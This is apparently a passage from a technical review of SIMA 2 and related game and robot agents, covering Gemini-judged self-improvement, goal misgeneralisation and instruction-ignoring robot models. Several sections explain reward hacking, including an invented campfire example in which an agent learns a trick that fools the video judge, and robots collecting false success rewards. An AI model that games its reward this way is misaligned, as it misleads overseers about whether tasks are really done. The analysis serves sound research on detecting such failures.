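A member of the team guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a series of instructions. The agent scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of slime before reaching a checkpoint called the Campsite, where the team stopped. When the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, SIMA 2 worked out that it had to hold the left mouse button to use the suction device.

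That episode shows how the two kinds of skill work together. Pretraining let the agent read the prompt and relate it to the slime, while game training had taught it how to aim and hold a button. It needed no prior knowledge of The Gunk because the game supplied the missing information.

This was a demonstration rather than a test, and the team doesn't report a success rate or how often an instruction failed or had to be repeated. A person decided what SIMA 2 should do next, so the agent didn't have to plan its way through the opening. Early levels of a game usually teach beginners with frequent prompts that SIMA 2 could read, and later chapters might give it less help.

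### Photorealistic worlds from Genie 3

Genie 3 is a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next view of a scene in response to a player's actions. It turns a text description or an image into a world that someone can explore in real time with a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team used it to create photorealistic city streets and natural landscapes, then asked SIMA 2 to go to particular places in them.

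SIMA 2 had learned to act only in video games and research environments, but it could find its way to points of interest in a range of scenes that Genie 3 had just generated. Those exact scenes can't have been in anyone's training data, which is never fully certain for a published game.

Photorealistic scenes may be easier for Gemini to recognise than the blocks of Minecraft, since general image data includes many photographs of streets and forests. Actions learned in games still worked for simple movement when a neural network generated the world. However, the controls were of a familiar kind, and the demonstrations consist mainly of navigation, with no crafting, combat or complicated menus, so the new worlds did not necessarily pose harder tasks.

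The team presents these zero-shot results as examples, again without a success rate or a comparison with people or SIMA 1. The examples show that SIMA 2 can sometimes navigate realistic-looking surroundings. In separate experiments, the team trained the agent further inside ASKA and Genie 3, so those later agents were no longer new to these worlds.

### Claims about robots

The SIMA Team sees the photorealistic worlds as a step towards the physical world. The announcement of *SIMA 2* says the agent offers "a strong path toward application in robotics" and lists navigation, tool use and working with others as basic skills a robot would need. The technical paper suggests that the same agent might control a robot through a keyboard and mouse. Abi Raad and colleagues had expressed a similar hope for SIMA 1. None of these publications reports a test on a robot.

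Google DeepMind's newer robot models don't supply the missing evidence of transfer from games to robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a model that can make a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf. The announcement doesn't mention SIMA or training in games, and it includes no measurement of such transfer. Google DeepMind names models other than SIMA as the basis for two related robot models. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the model that plans a robot's tasks as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a smaller model for controlling robots as based on Gemma, another family of Google models.

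Parada does report that the on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a different shape and different sensors. The claim is impressive, but it concerns transfer between robots and has no bearing on whether playing Valheim helps.

Julian Togelius is open to the idea that SIMA 2 could be useful in robotics. According to NYU Tandon, he also said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games." A robot has to keep its balance, but it doesn't have to learn new menus and physical laws, as an agent may have to in each new game.

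Researchers could measure transfer from games by training two copies of a robot model on the same robot data and adding game recordings for only one. If the games help, that copy should succeed more often or need fewer demonstrations to learn a new task. Gato, which trained on games and robot data together, is the nearest comparison among the five agents. It only roughly matched a network trained on block stacking alone, so there was no clear sign that games had improved its robot control.

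## Self-improvement with tasks and rewards from Gemini

In the zero-shot tests, SIMA 2's weights stayed fixed while it played ASKA and explored Genie 3 worlds. In other experiments, it practised in these environments and learned from its own attempts, without human demonstrations from either. Gemini scored the attempts and, in the full version of the method, also proposed the tasks.

### The practice loop

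SIMA 2's earlier RL stage used programs to check the agent's attempts. For practice in new worlds, the team replaced these programs with a *reward model*, a Gemini model that scores a video of each attempt. People had suggested most of the earlier tasks, but here another Gemini model, the *task setter*, suggested them.

The full loop has five steps:

1. The task setter proposes an instruction that SIMA 2 can probably carry out from the current state of the game, such as "Pick up the sticks".
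2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. The reward model scores the video from 0 to 100, following a written rubric. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The attempt and its score go into a dataset, and the team trains SIMA 2 on it.
5. The updated agent returns to the game and collects more attempts.

The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it acted. An agent that opens three unrelated menus before picking up the sticks should score lower than one that walks straight to them. To calibrate the rubric, the team had people compare pairs of recorded attempts, then adjusted the prompt until Gemini's scores matched those people's preferences on a small dataset. *SIMA 2* doesn't report how close the match was, or how often the reward model accepts a failed attempt.

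The team can steer practice by changing the task setter's prompt. It can also give the task setter the agent's latest scores, so that the task setter proposes more of the tasks the agent does poorly on. XLand and AdA also adapted their training tasks to the agent's ability, but used calculations on its scores and prediction errors.

The paper describes step 4 only as training the agent on the scored attempts. This could mean fine-tuning only on attempts that scored at least 50, so that the agent imitates its own successes. Such a filter would treat scores of 55 and 95 alike and discard the failures. Step 4 could also mean RL that uses the exact score and makes low-scoring behaviour less likely. The paper also omits the number of attempts per round, the version of Gemini that scored them, and whether the training mix still included human play and general data.

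The abstract of *SIMA 2* describes the agent as learning new skills "from scratch", but the agent starts practising with what it learned from Gemini's pretraining, human play and RL in ten other worlds.

### Exact rewards and judged rewards

XLand's simulator calculated each reward from the true state of the world. The Gemini reward model has to infer success from images:

| | XLand | SIMA 2's practice loop |
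|---|---|---|
| Form of the goal | Logical formula | English instruction |
| Evidence used for the reward | Complete state of the simulator | Video of the attempt |
| Timing | Every step | One score per attempt |
| Range of goals | Combinations of 212 basic statements | Anything Gemini can recognise in a video |
| Possible errors | The formula may not express what the designers wanted | The instruction may be unclear, or Gemini may misjudge the video |

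An XLand agent can satisfy a formula in an unexpected way, but it can't earn a reward unless the formula is true. SIMA 2 can earn a high score for an attempt that only looks successful. But the team can train it on "Extinguish the campfire" without accessing ASKA's internal state or writing a program to detect extinguished fires.

### Practice in ASKA

In the first experiment, SIMA 2 practised a fixed set of tasks that people had supplied, without the task setter, which let the team measure improvement on the same tasks from one round to the next. The tasks included gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter, walking to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut.

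At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. It had learned to find the rain collector and the workshop hut, and to put out a campfire.

A score above 50 on every task doesn't necessarily mean that every attempt succeeded. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, five attempts scoring 90, 90, 80, 20 and 20 would average 60, even though two of them failed. The team tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so the experiment doesn't show whether its new skills carried over to other instructions.

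The second experiment used the full loop. The team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance in ASKA, such as gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. SIMA 2 initially struggled with the crafting menu, which differs from the menus in its training games. The task setter gave it more practice with crafting, and it eventually learned to use the menu.

To test the resulting agent, the team had a person guide it through ASKA's *technology tree*, the sequence of items and buildings a player must unlock, in a new game. The published part of the tree covers the minimum needed to summon the first villager. The agent built a shelter within the one-hour limit and progressed much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

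As in The Gunk, a person chose each next step, so the test doesn't measure planning. The paper doesn't report how many times the team ran the test, or whether the person knew which agent was playing. One agent could have gotten further than another because the person instructed it more patiently or precisely.

### Practice in Genie 3 worlds

In the third experiment, SIMA 2 practised in photorealistic cities generated by Genie 3, and the team then tested it in natural landscapes. Most tasks involved navigation. One training task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom.

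SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also outscored the original agent on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. It had probably become better at searching for a named object or at moving around in Genie 3, since memorised city routes wouldn't have helped there. The result is narrower than the phrase "open-ended self-improvement" suggests, since both sets of worlds came from the same generator and the tasks were similar.

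### Using the same judge for training and testing

In the fixed-task experiment in ASKA, the same reward model provided the training signal and measured progress. If it consistently overrates some behaviour, training will make that behaviour more common and the scores will rise, even if the agent doesn't complete more tasks.

The comparison with people has the same weakness. The reward model also scored the human players' recordings, and its rubric penalises unnecessary actions. An experienced player who stops to look around may lose points, whereas SIMA 2 was trained to score well on this rubric. Its higher average score is therefore weak evidence that it plays these tasks better than people.

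Testing in new Genie 3 worlds rules out memorised routes, but not possible errors in Gemini's scoring. If Gemini tends to accept an attempt when the agent only gets close to the target, it may do so in forests as well as in cities. The paper reports no other measure of success for this experiment.

The technology-tree test is the strongest evidence of real improvement. ASKA's rules determine whether the player has the materials for a shelter and whether the shelter gets built, so an agent can't pass just by getting a high score from the reward model. The published images of SIMA 2 extinguishing a campfire are also independent of that score, but they are selected examples.

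The team could have checked the other ASKA results by rerunning its zero-shot tests in the game after the agent had practised. Those tests used programs that detect success from the screen. The team also used human judges for other games. The paper reports no results from either method for the agents that practised in ASKA.

### How a judge's mistakes affect training

Suppose SIMA 2 succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and the reward model accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. These error rates are invented, since the team hasn't published the real ones. The reward model would then accept 18 successes and 8 failures, so only 69% of the 26 accepted attempts would be successes.

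In general, if p is the true success rate, a the share of successes that the judge accepts and b the share of failures it accepts,

share of accepted attempts that really succeeded = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Other invented values give quite different results:

| True success rate (p) | Successes accepted (a) | Failures accepted (b) | Success rate according to the judge | Accepted attempts that really succeeded |
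|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% | 69% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% | 20% | 92% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% | 97% |

In the third row, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, so the measured success rate is exactly right, but 40% of the attempts the judge accepts are failures. The fourth row shows that a completely new skill is the hardest case, because when real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge accepts mostly failures.

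Mistakes do more damage when they favour a particular behaviour. Suppose all 8 wrongly accepted attempts end with the agent standing where the video doesn't show that the campfire is still burning, and that the judge accepts this trick every time. Suppose also that each round of training makes the agent reproduce the accepted attempts in the same proportions:

| Stage | Real successes | Attempts using the trick | Success rate according to the judge |
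|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| After 1 round | 69% | 31% | 93% |
| After 2 rounds | 67% | 33% | 93% |
| After 11 rounds | 44% | 56% | 96% |

The first round more than triples the true success rate, so an imperfect judge can be very useful. After that, the trick slowly replaces real success, because the judge accepts the trick every time but rejects a tenth of real successes. The judge's figures keep rising while the agent gets worse. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns more reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward than by doing the task.

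### Earlier rewards and tasks from pretrained models

Google DeepMind researchers, several of whom later worked on SIMA 2, had already tested a pretrained model as a source of rewards. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues used models of the CLIP family, which learn to match images with captions. For an image o and a goal g, they calculated

p(g | o) = exp(s(o, g)/τ) / Σ exp(s(o, g′)/τ),

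where s measures how well the image matches a description, τ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from poor ones, and the sum covers the goal and a set of alternatives. The agent received a reward of 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The image therefore had to match "lift the mug", say, clearly better than it matched the other goals on the list.

The agent started from random weights and learned through RL, with CLIP as its only source of reward. It practised finding, lifting and placing objects in Playhouse, and opening apps on a simulated Android phone. Baumli and colleagues also recorded the simulator's true reward but did not train on it. The two rewards rose together, though CLIP's was consistently off by some margin. They saw no reward hacking within their training budget, although longer training might have produced some.

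Increasing the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made its judgements more accurate, which also raised the agent's true score on held-out goals. Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions tend to describe what an image shows rather than the action that led to it.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that larger CLIP models gave better rewards. It warned that rewards are more likely to be wrong when a task is too complicated to describe in one prompt, and left open how reliable such rewards would remain when an agent trains to maximise them.

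Gemini's role as task setter has a precedent in *OMNI* (2023), which used a language model to choose interesting tasks for an agent. An open-ended world contains endless tasks an agent could learn, but few are worth learning. Moving a ball to a slightly different position, for example, counts as a new task but a pointless one. *OMNI* assumed that the model had learned from people's writing what they find interesting. Choosing tasks this way worked better than choosing them at random or only by how fast the agent was learning.

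*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to the worlds themselves. It uses a language model to describe a task and write code for a simulated world and its rewards. An RL agent then practises the task with a small robot. Tasks that the agent learns go into an archive, which the language model uses to develop harder ones. For instance, after agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model generated a bridge with both. When an agent failed on terrain with obstacles, the model generated an easier course with fewer of them.

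Faldor and colleagues wanted a vision-language model to judge success, but early tests showed that such models were not accurate enough, so they had a language model write a checking program instead. This program is separate from the code that rewards the agent during practice, so the agent has less opportunity to exploit it. Some judging errors remained. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the program's verdicts 72.7% of the time.

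An agreement rate is a poor measure of how useful a judge is for training. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, a judge that rejects every attempt is right 80% of the time but gives the agent nothing to learn from. For the Gemini reward model too, the share of failures it wrongly accepts would be more informative than its overall agreement with people.

*OMNI-EPIC* also differs from SIMA 2 in that it trains a separate specialist for each task, while the SIMA Team improves a single agent that can already follow instructions. Jeff Clune, a senior researcher on *OMNI-EPIC*, was also on the SIMA 2 team.

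### Evidence from robots

Robots pose a similar problem to commercial games, because no program can read the true state of a kitchen or a workbench. Robotics researchers have achieved large improvements but have also seen clear cases of reward hacking.

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a pretrained vision and language model called PaLI on recordings of robots. It learned both to act and to predict d, the number of steps left before the robot reaches its goal. During practice, the reward for each step was

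r = d(before the step) − d(after the step).

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot drops the object and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward is −23. An attempt counts as successful once the prediction is close to zero. The researchers froze the copy of the model that supplied the rewards, so the scoring didn't change as the robot learned.

On a real robot that pushes blocks around a table, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from roughly 62% to 87%. The number of practice attempts was only about 3% of the number in the human recordings. One person could supervise several robots, because the model supplied the rewards and the person only had to reset the table occasionally.

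Ghasemipour and colleagues also measured how much pretraining contributed to the rewards. In a simulated version of the task, they started every policy from the same PaLI model and changed only the model that supplied the rewards. PaLI worked best as the reward model. A version with separately trained vision and language parts did worse, and one that started from random weights gave unreliable results, with little improvement when recordings were scarce. The SIMA Team didn't run a comparable ablation of its Gemini reward model, so this robot experiment is better evidence that pretrained knowledge can help an agent by improving its reward model, not only the agent itself.

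The method also worked with an object that did not appear in the robot data. Two robots practised pushing a plastic banana for about eight hours, and their success rate rose from 63% to 85%. An off-centre push tends to spin a banana, and the robots learned to push it at the middle or the tips. SIMA 2 similarly learned to deal with unfamiliar objects in ASKA through practice.

The judge couldn't always determine whether the agent had succeeded, though. In a simulated task that required pushing a peg all the way into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers had to add a reward from the simulator. Success rates could also fall if practice continued after they had peaked, and the researchers suggested that the agent was optimising the reward too far. The true success rate in the invented campfire example falls for a similar reason.

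Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report a much worse case in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only a pretrained vision and language model's success ratings as the reward. The reward increased during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often marked the task as complete too early, sometimes as soon as the robot had picked up the part, and the robot learned to collect those false rewards.

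To prevent this, the researchers used between 3 and 10 demonstrations to improve the judge's instructions before the robot started training. Another model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the version with the highest value of

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The small second weight prioritizes avoiding false rewards, but it could also make the judge reject everything, so the researchers ran the search several times and chose the best result. Robots trained with the improved instructions did better than those trained with other model-based rewards.

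Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found in *VLAW* that an unmodified vision and language model was not accurate enough as a judge, so they fine-tuned it on real robot attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. A robot model then practised both in the real world and inside a world model, and learned by imitating the attempts that the judge accepted. Its success rate on real tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard rose by 39.2 percentage points.

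That experiment is relevant to practice in Genie 3 because a world model can make mistakes. Guo and colleagues note that world models trained mainly on successful demonstrations tend to predict success too often. Such a model might show a robot holding a cup that would have slipped in reality, and even a perfect judge of the video would reward the failure. They reduced the problem by also training the world model on failed attempts. SIMA 2's navigation tasks in Genie 3 depend less on precise physics than grasping or building would.

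Reward hacking can also affect the training of world models. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes training such models with two general-purpose reward models for video. Some generated videos scored highly although they did not show the task being done.

Baumli and colleagues may have avoided reward hacking because a single image usually shows whether an app is open or an object is in the agent's hand. Nut assembly is harder to judge, because an almost finished attempt looks much like a finished one. ASKA includes both kinds of task. A screenshot shows whether a menu is open, but the reward model may struggle more to tell whether the agent has collected the berries or only walked past them.

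### Learning from experience or from human standards

*SIMA 2* links its agent to a wider argument for learning through interaction. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. David Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a Turing Award-winning RL researcher.

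Their argument starts from the view that progress based only on supervised learning from human data is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Physics World reported that Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deeper question of "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

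Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that they date the start of the new era to this system, which learned through repeated interaction with a formal proof checker. The checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

Silver and Sutton call a reward *grounded* when it comes from the results of an action. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* gives as examples a health agent that observes whether a user's sleep has improved and a coding agent that runs a program to see whether it passes its tests. Grounded rewards can correct mistaken beliefs an agent has picked up from human data.

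SIMA 2's practice loop fits this description only in part. The agent acts, sees what happens and learns from the result, but human data still shapes much of the process:

| Part of the loop | Human contribution |
|---|---|
| Initial skills | Gemini's pretraining data and recordings of human play |
| Choice of tasks | People supplied the fixed set in ASKA; the team told the task setter which skills to emphasise |
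| Standard of success | Gemini's judgement, with a rubric adjusted to human preferences |
| Attempts | None; SIMA 2 generates them |

*OMNI* uses language models explicitly because they have learned what people find interesting. A language model that sets tasks may keep inventing new ones, but it will tend to choose those that people would recognise as worthwhile.

This reply to Silver and Sutton is compatible with SIMA 2 doing more than copying people. Recognising that a fire has gone out is easier than putting it out, so a judge trained on human data can reward a method that no person has demonstrated. *Experience Is More Than Reward* adds that people also learn from one another through language, so inherited standards are a normal part of learning. However, the reward model can reward only successes that are shown to it and that it can recognise. If SIMA 2 found a better strategy whose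 benefits appeared an hour later, the reward model might give it a low score based on a short video.

The SIMA Team could test how much this matters by training two copies of SIMA 2 on ASKA tasks that produce a clear message on the screen. One copy would receive rewards from Gemini and the other from a program that detects the message. If the two copies completed the tasks equally often, Gemini's judgement would be an adequate substitute for a grounded reward, at least on tasks where both kinds of reward are available.

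## Do the agents pursue the goal they are given?

An agent can pass a test without pursuing the goal in its input. If a room contains nothing to pick up except a tin of soup, an agent that always grabs the nearest object will succeed at "pick up the soup", even if it ignores the instruction. To say that an agent pursues its goal is to make up to three claims:

- Its behaviour changes when the goal changes.
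- It recognises when it has met the goal.
- It keeps to the goal when a familiar cue points to a different action.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. An agent could change direction after every new instruction and still walk past the object the user asked for.

### Changing the goal during an episode

SIMA 1 scored low without instructions, which shows that its behaviour depended on them. Stooke and colleagues tested the XLand agent more directly by changing its goal mid-episode, which had never happened in training.

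The researchers tested how the agent handled a change of goal in the middle of an episode. They used 500 test tasks in which the goal was a single relation and the other players did nothing. Each episode lasted 1,350 steps instead of 900. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which didn't count towards its score, and a different goal for the remaining 900. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test but erased the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost the same in both versions, so having pursued the old goal did not hinder it in pursuing the new one.

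The network's design makes switching goals easier, because its memory doesn't receive the goal as input and so retains little of the old one to interfere with the new. Goals with a single relation are also the easiest to switch between. An agent halfway through arranging three cubes might have more trouble.

SIMA 2 must also respond to changes of instruction. Otherwise it could hardly complete its tests with several instructions in sequence.

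### Recognising success without seeing the reward

The XLand agent cannot see its reward, so it has to recognise success from what it sees in the scene. If it could see the reward, it could keep moving things around until the reward became 1 and then stop, without relating its goal to the scene.

In Stop Rolling, a hand-written XLand task, an agent earns reward while a sphere on a slope is neither touching the bottom floor nor in a player's hands. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and let it drop, which earned reward for a moment. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down. It often trapped the sphere between its body and the wall, then stood still and collected reward until the episode ended. It did this without a reward signal to indicate that this was a good place to stay.

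The episode with the three cubes is less clear. The agent had brought the cubes together after about 10 seconds, but then looked at them and started moving them again, as if it had noticed that the black and yellow cubes were too close. At about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked again and left the cubes alone. However, the network's activity did not show the pattern that accompanied success in two other recorded episodes, and Stooke and colleagues describe the agent as "clearly not content". The agent may have stopped with only a weak indication that it had succeeded. They suggest that this kind of trial and error is a fallback for tasks the agent can't solve directly.

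The Adaptive Agent provides weaker evidence that agents can recognize success, because it receives its previous reward as an input. When it finds a combination that works and repeats it in the next trial, it may be responding to the reward rather than to the sight of the goal object. Its improvement over several trials therefore shows that it learns from reward, but not how well it could judge success from images alone.

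### Signs of success inside the network

Stooke and colleagues also looked for a representation of success inside the XLand agent. They recorded the activity of the agent's neural network during 30,000 episodes and used it to train a *Kohonen network*, a flat map on which similar patterns of activity lie close together. They labelled each moment with facts about the game, such as whether the agent was holding an object or earning reward. If rewarded moments cluster in particular parts of the map, the activity contains information about success.

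To measure how much, they used *balanced accuracy*:

½ × (share of true cases identified + share of false cases identified).

If the agent earns reward at 100 of 1,000 moments, a method that always answers "no reward" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers counted a fact as represented if the map allowed a balanced accuracy of at least 80%.

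| Fact | Represented in the network? |
|---|---|
| The agent is earning reward | Yes |
| It is earning reward, and the network correctly predicts the conditions responsible | Yes |
| It is more than one condition away from reward | Yes |
| The state of every condition in the goal, including options it isn't pursuing | No |

The network therefore kept track of success on the option the agent was pursuing but not of the whole formula.

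Part of this representation came from direct training. The simulator supplied correct answers to train the branch that predicts the goal's conditions. The training algorithm also pushed the agent's estimate of future reward towards a second estimate, which had access to the last reward and was used only in training. During a test, the network had to work out from its observations whether it was succeeding, but it had not learned to do this from reward alone.

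A network may also contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. In this agent, the predictions about the conditions feed into the part of the network that chooses actions. But the researchers didn't alter the network's activity to test whether a false sign of success would make the agent stop.

The agent's switching between options needs similar caution. When the agent abandoned the orange floor because a yellow sphere had come into view, Stooke and colleagues saw this as "hinting at intentional decisions". But the goal-attention module is designed to make such switches. The design requires the module's estimate for a whole goal to be at least as high as its estimate for the best option, and this held about 90% of the time for goals with several options. The agent still had to learn that seeing a yellow sphere made one option more promising.

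### Stopping and asking questions in SIMA 2

According to *SIMA 2*, requiring signs of success to stay on the screen selects for "more intentional behavior". The paper doesn't report separate scores for tests with this requirement or for tests that limit actions after completion, so it's unclear how reliably the agent stops after completing a task.

The team also used no-action steps in the bridge examples to train the agent to stop, and extra "shaped" rewards in some RL tasks to train it to follow instructions. The paper doesn't specify which behaviours earned these rewards.

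An agent could learn to stop after a short task without recognising success. For example, it could pass "open the map" by pressing one key and then waiting. Researchers could check this by making the key fail on the first press. An agent that recognises success should press it again rather than keep waiting. A fixed routine is a less likely explanation when the agent has to search. SIMA 2 walked to a campfire in ASKA and reported that it had found it, although no fixed number of steps leads to one.

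The team also states that SIMA 2 can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. With two houses in view, it might ask which one the user means, while a simpler agent would just walk to the nearer one. Asking would suggest that the agent had detected that its goal was incomplete. But the paper gives no example or success rate, and a model trained on dialogue might ask questions even when the request is clear. A test would have to compare how often it asks after clear and ambiguous instructions.

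### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent may recognise its goal in ordinary cases but have learned to follow something that usually accompanies it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with agents trained from scratch. In the 2D game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

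The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward defined. If an agent dies or gets stuck instead, that is a failure of capability.

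A success rate alone may not show whether an agent is pursuing its goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right got the coin in 59.13% of levels with new coin positions, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

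Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was pursuing instead. Its network has one part that chooses actions and another, the *critic*, that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent trying to be at the wall should have stopped there, but this one walked through in all 114 cases. In place of the coin, the critic had learned to value being at the wall and the other part had learned to move right, so we can't say the agent had a single wrong goal.

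They found other kinds of substitute in mazes:

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | The agent went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them |

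Choosing the yellow gem is not clearly a mistake, because training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. A goal input such as "go to the line" could specify which one matters, but only if the agent had learned to use those words when colour and shape conflict.

More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins placed anywhere.

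These agents had no description of the goal in their input, whereas the XLand agent did, and XLand's generator constantly changed the goals and the positions of objects. The XLand agent therefore had little chance to learn that "near the purple sphere" means "go right". But varied training can't remove a regularity that every training task shares, as the XLand agent showed by falling into pits it couldn't escape.

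### Robot models that ignore their instructions

Recent tests of vision-language-action models for robots show that pretraining on language doesn't solve the problem, even if the agent already knows what the instruction means. Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard test tasks differ from the training tasks only in tiny changes to where the objects start.

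This gives a model little reason to listen. Suppose each scene in training comes with only one instruction, so that the instruction l is a function f(o) of the image o. Then

π(a | o, l) = π(a | o, f(o)),

and the right-hand side depends only on the image. A model that ignores the words can imitate the recordings as well as one that understands them.

Zhou and colleagues tested models that succeed on over 90% of the standard tasks. When they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before. When they kept the original instruction but replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space. These are individual examples, not measured rates, but success rates also fell sharply when the researchers moved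 objects or slightly changed the task. A newer model, π0.5, did somewhat better, with a success rate of 38% on one group of tasks with moved objects, where two older models scored zero.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*. Rewording the instructions lowered the models' success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than most other changes, such as moving the camera. That could mean the models understand language well or barely use it. To find out which, the researchers removed the instruction. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on one group of tasks, and its performance fell significantly only on long tasks. The researchers also changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

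Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore language completely. Their own scores show that this is too broad:

| Model | Original instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% |

OpenVLA lost 50 points when only the wording of its instructions changed, so it evidently used the words but performed poorly when they were unfamiliar.

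Whether a model needs language to succeed depends largely on the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's steering method added, π0 succeeded in 96.2% of the tasks in LIBERO's Object group, 79.0% in Spatial and 69.4% in Long, but only 5.4% in Goal. In the Goal group, several tasks share the same scene, so the model can't infer the task from the image alone.

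Researchers have also looked for the cause in the training data. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives models different but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and finds that the models often repeat well-practised behaviour instead. Its remedy, which works much like SIMA 1's classifier-free guidance, improved performance on the changed instructions without further training.

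A good score with reworded instructions is therefore not enough to show that an agent pursues the goal it is given. The robot model in *ΔWAM* (2026), for example, succeeds in 91.2% of the reworded tasks in LIBERO-Plus. Those tasks keep the original goal, so the score can't show whether the model would pick up a different object if asked.

SIMA 2's training makes it less likely that the agent ignores language completely. Its RL tasks included several instructions for the same position, so an agent that ignored the words would have lost reward. But it could still have learned strong associations from players' habits. If most players standing beside a workbench go on to use it, recordings annotated afterwards will mostly pair a workbench with an instruction to use it. *SIMA 2* doesn't report how the agent performs with a blank instruction, which would be an easy first check.

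### Goals or practised responses

The results are consistent with two explanations. The agents may represent a goal, compare it with the world and choose actions to reduce the difference, or they may have learned which practised behaviour goes with which instruction and scene.

The first evidence that the agents pursue goals is that their behavior is flexible. The XLand agent improvised a ramp to reach the upper floor, kept rearranging cubes until they satisfied a goal it had never had before, and adjusted when its goal changed halfway through. SIMA 2 searched an unfamiliar game for a campfire and stopped when it reached one. A goal explains all of these cases more simply than a separate habit for each.

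Langosco and colleagues turned this intuition into a calculation. They compared two explanations of a path τ through a small grid world, one in which the agent pursues some reward R and one in which it follows a fixed policy d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards,
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible policies.

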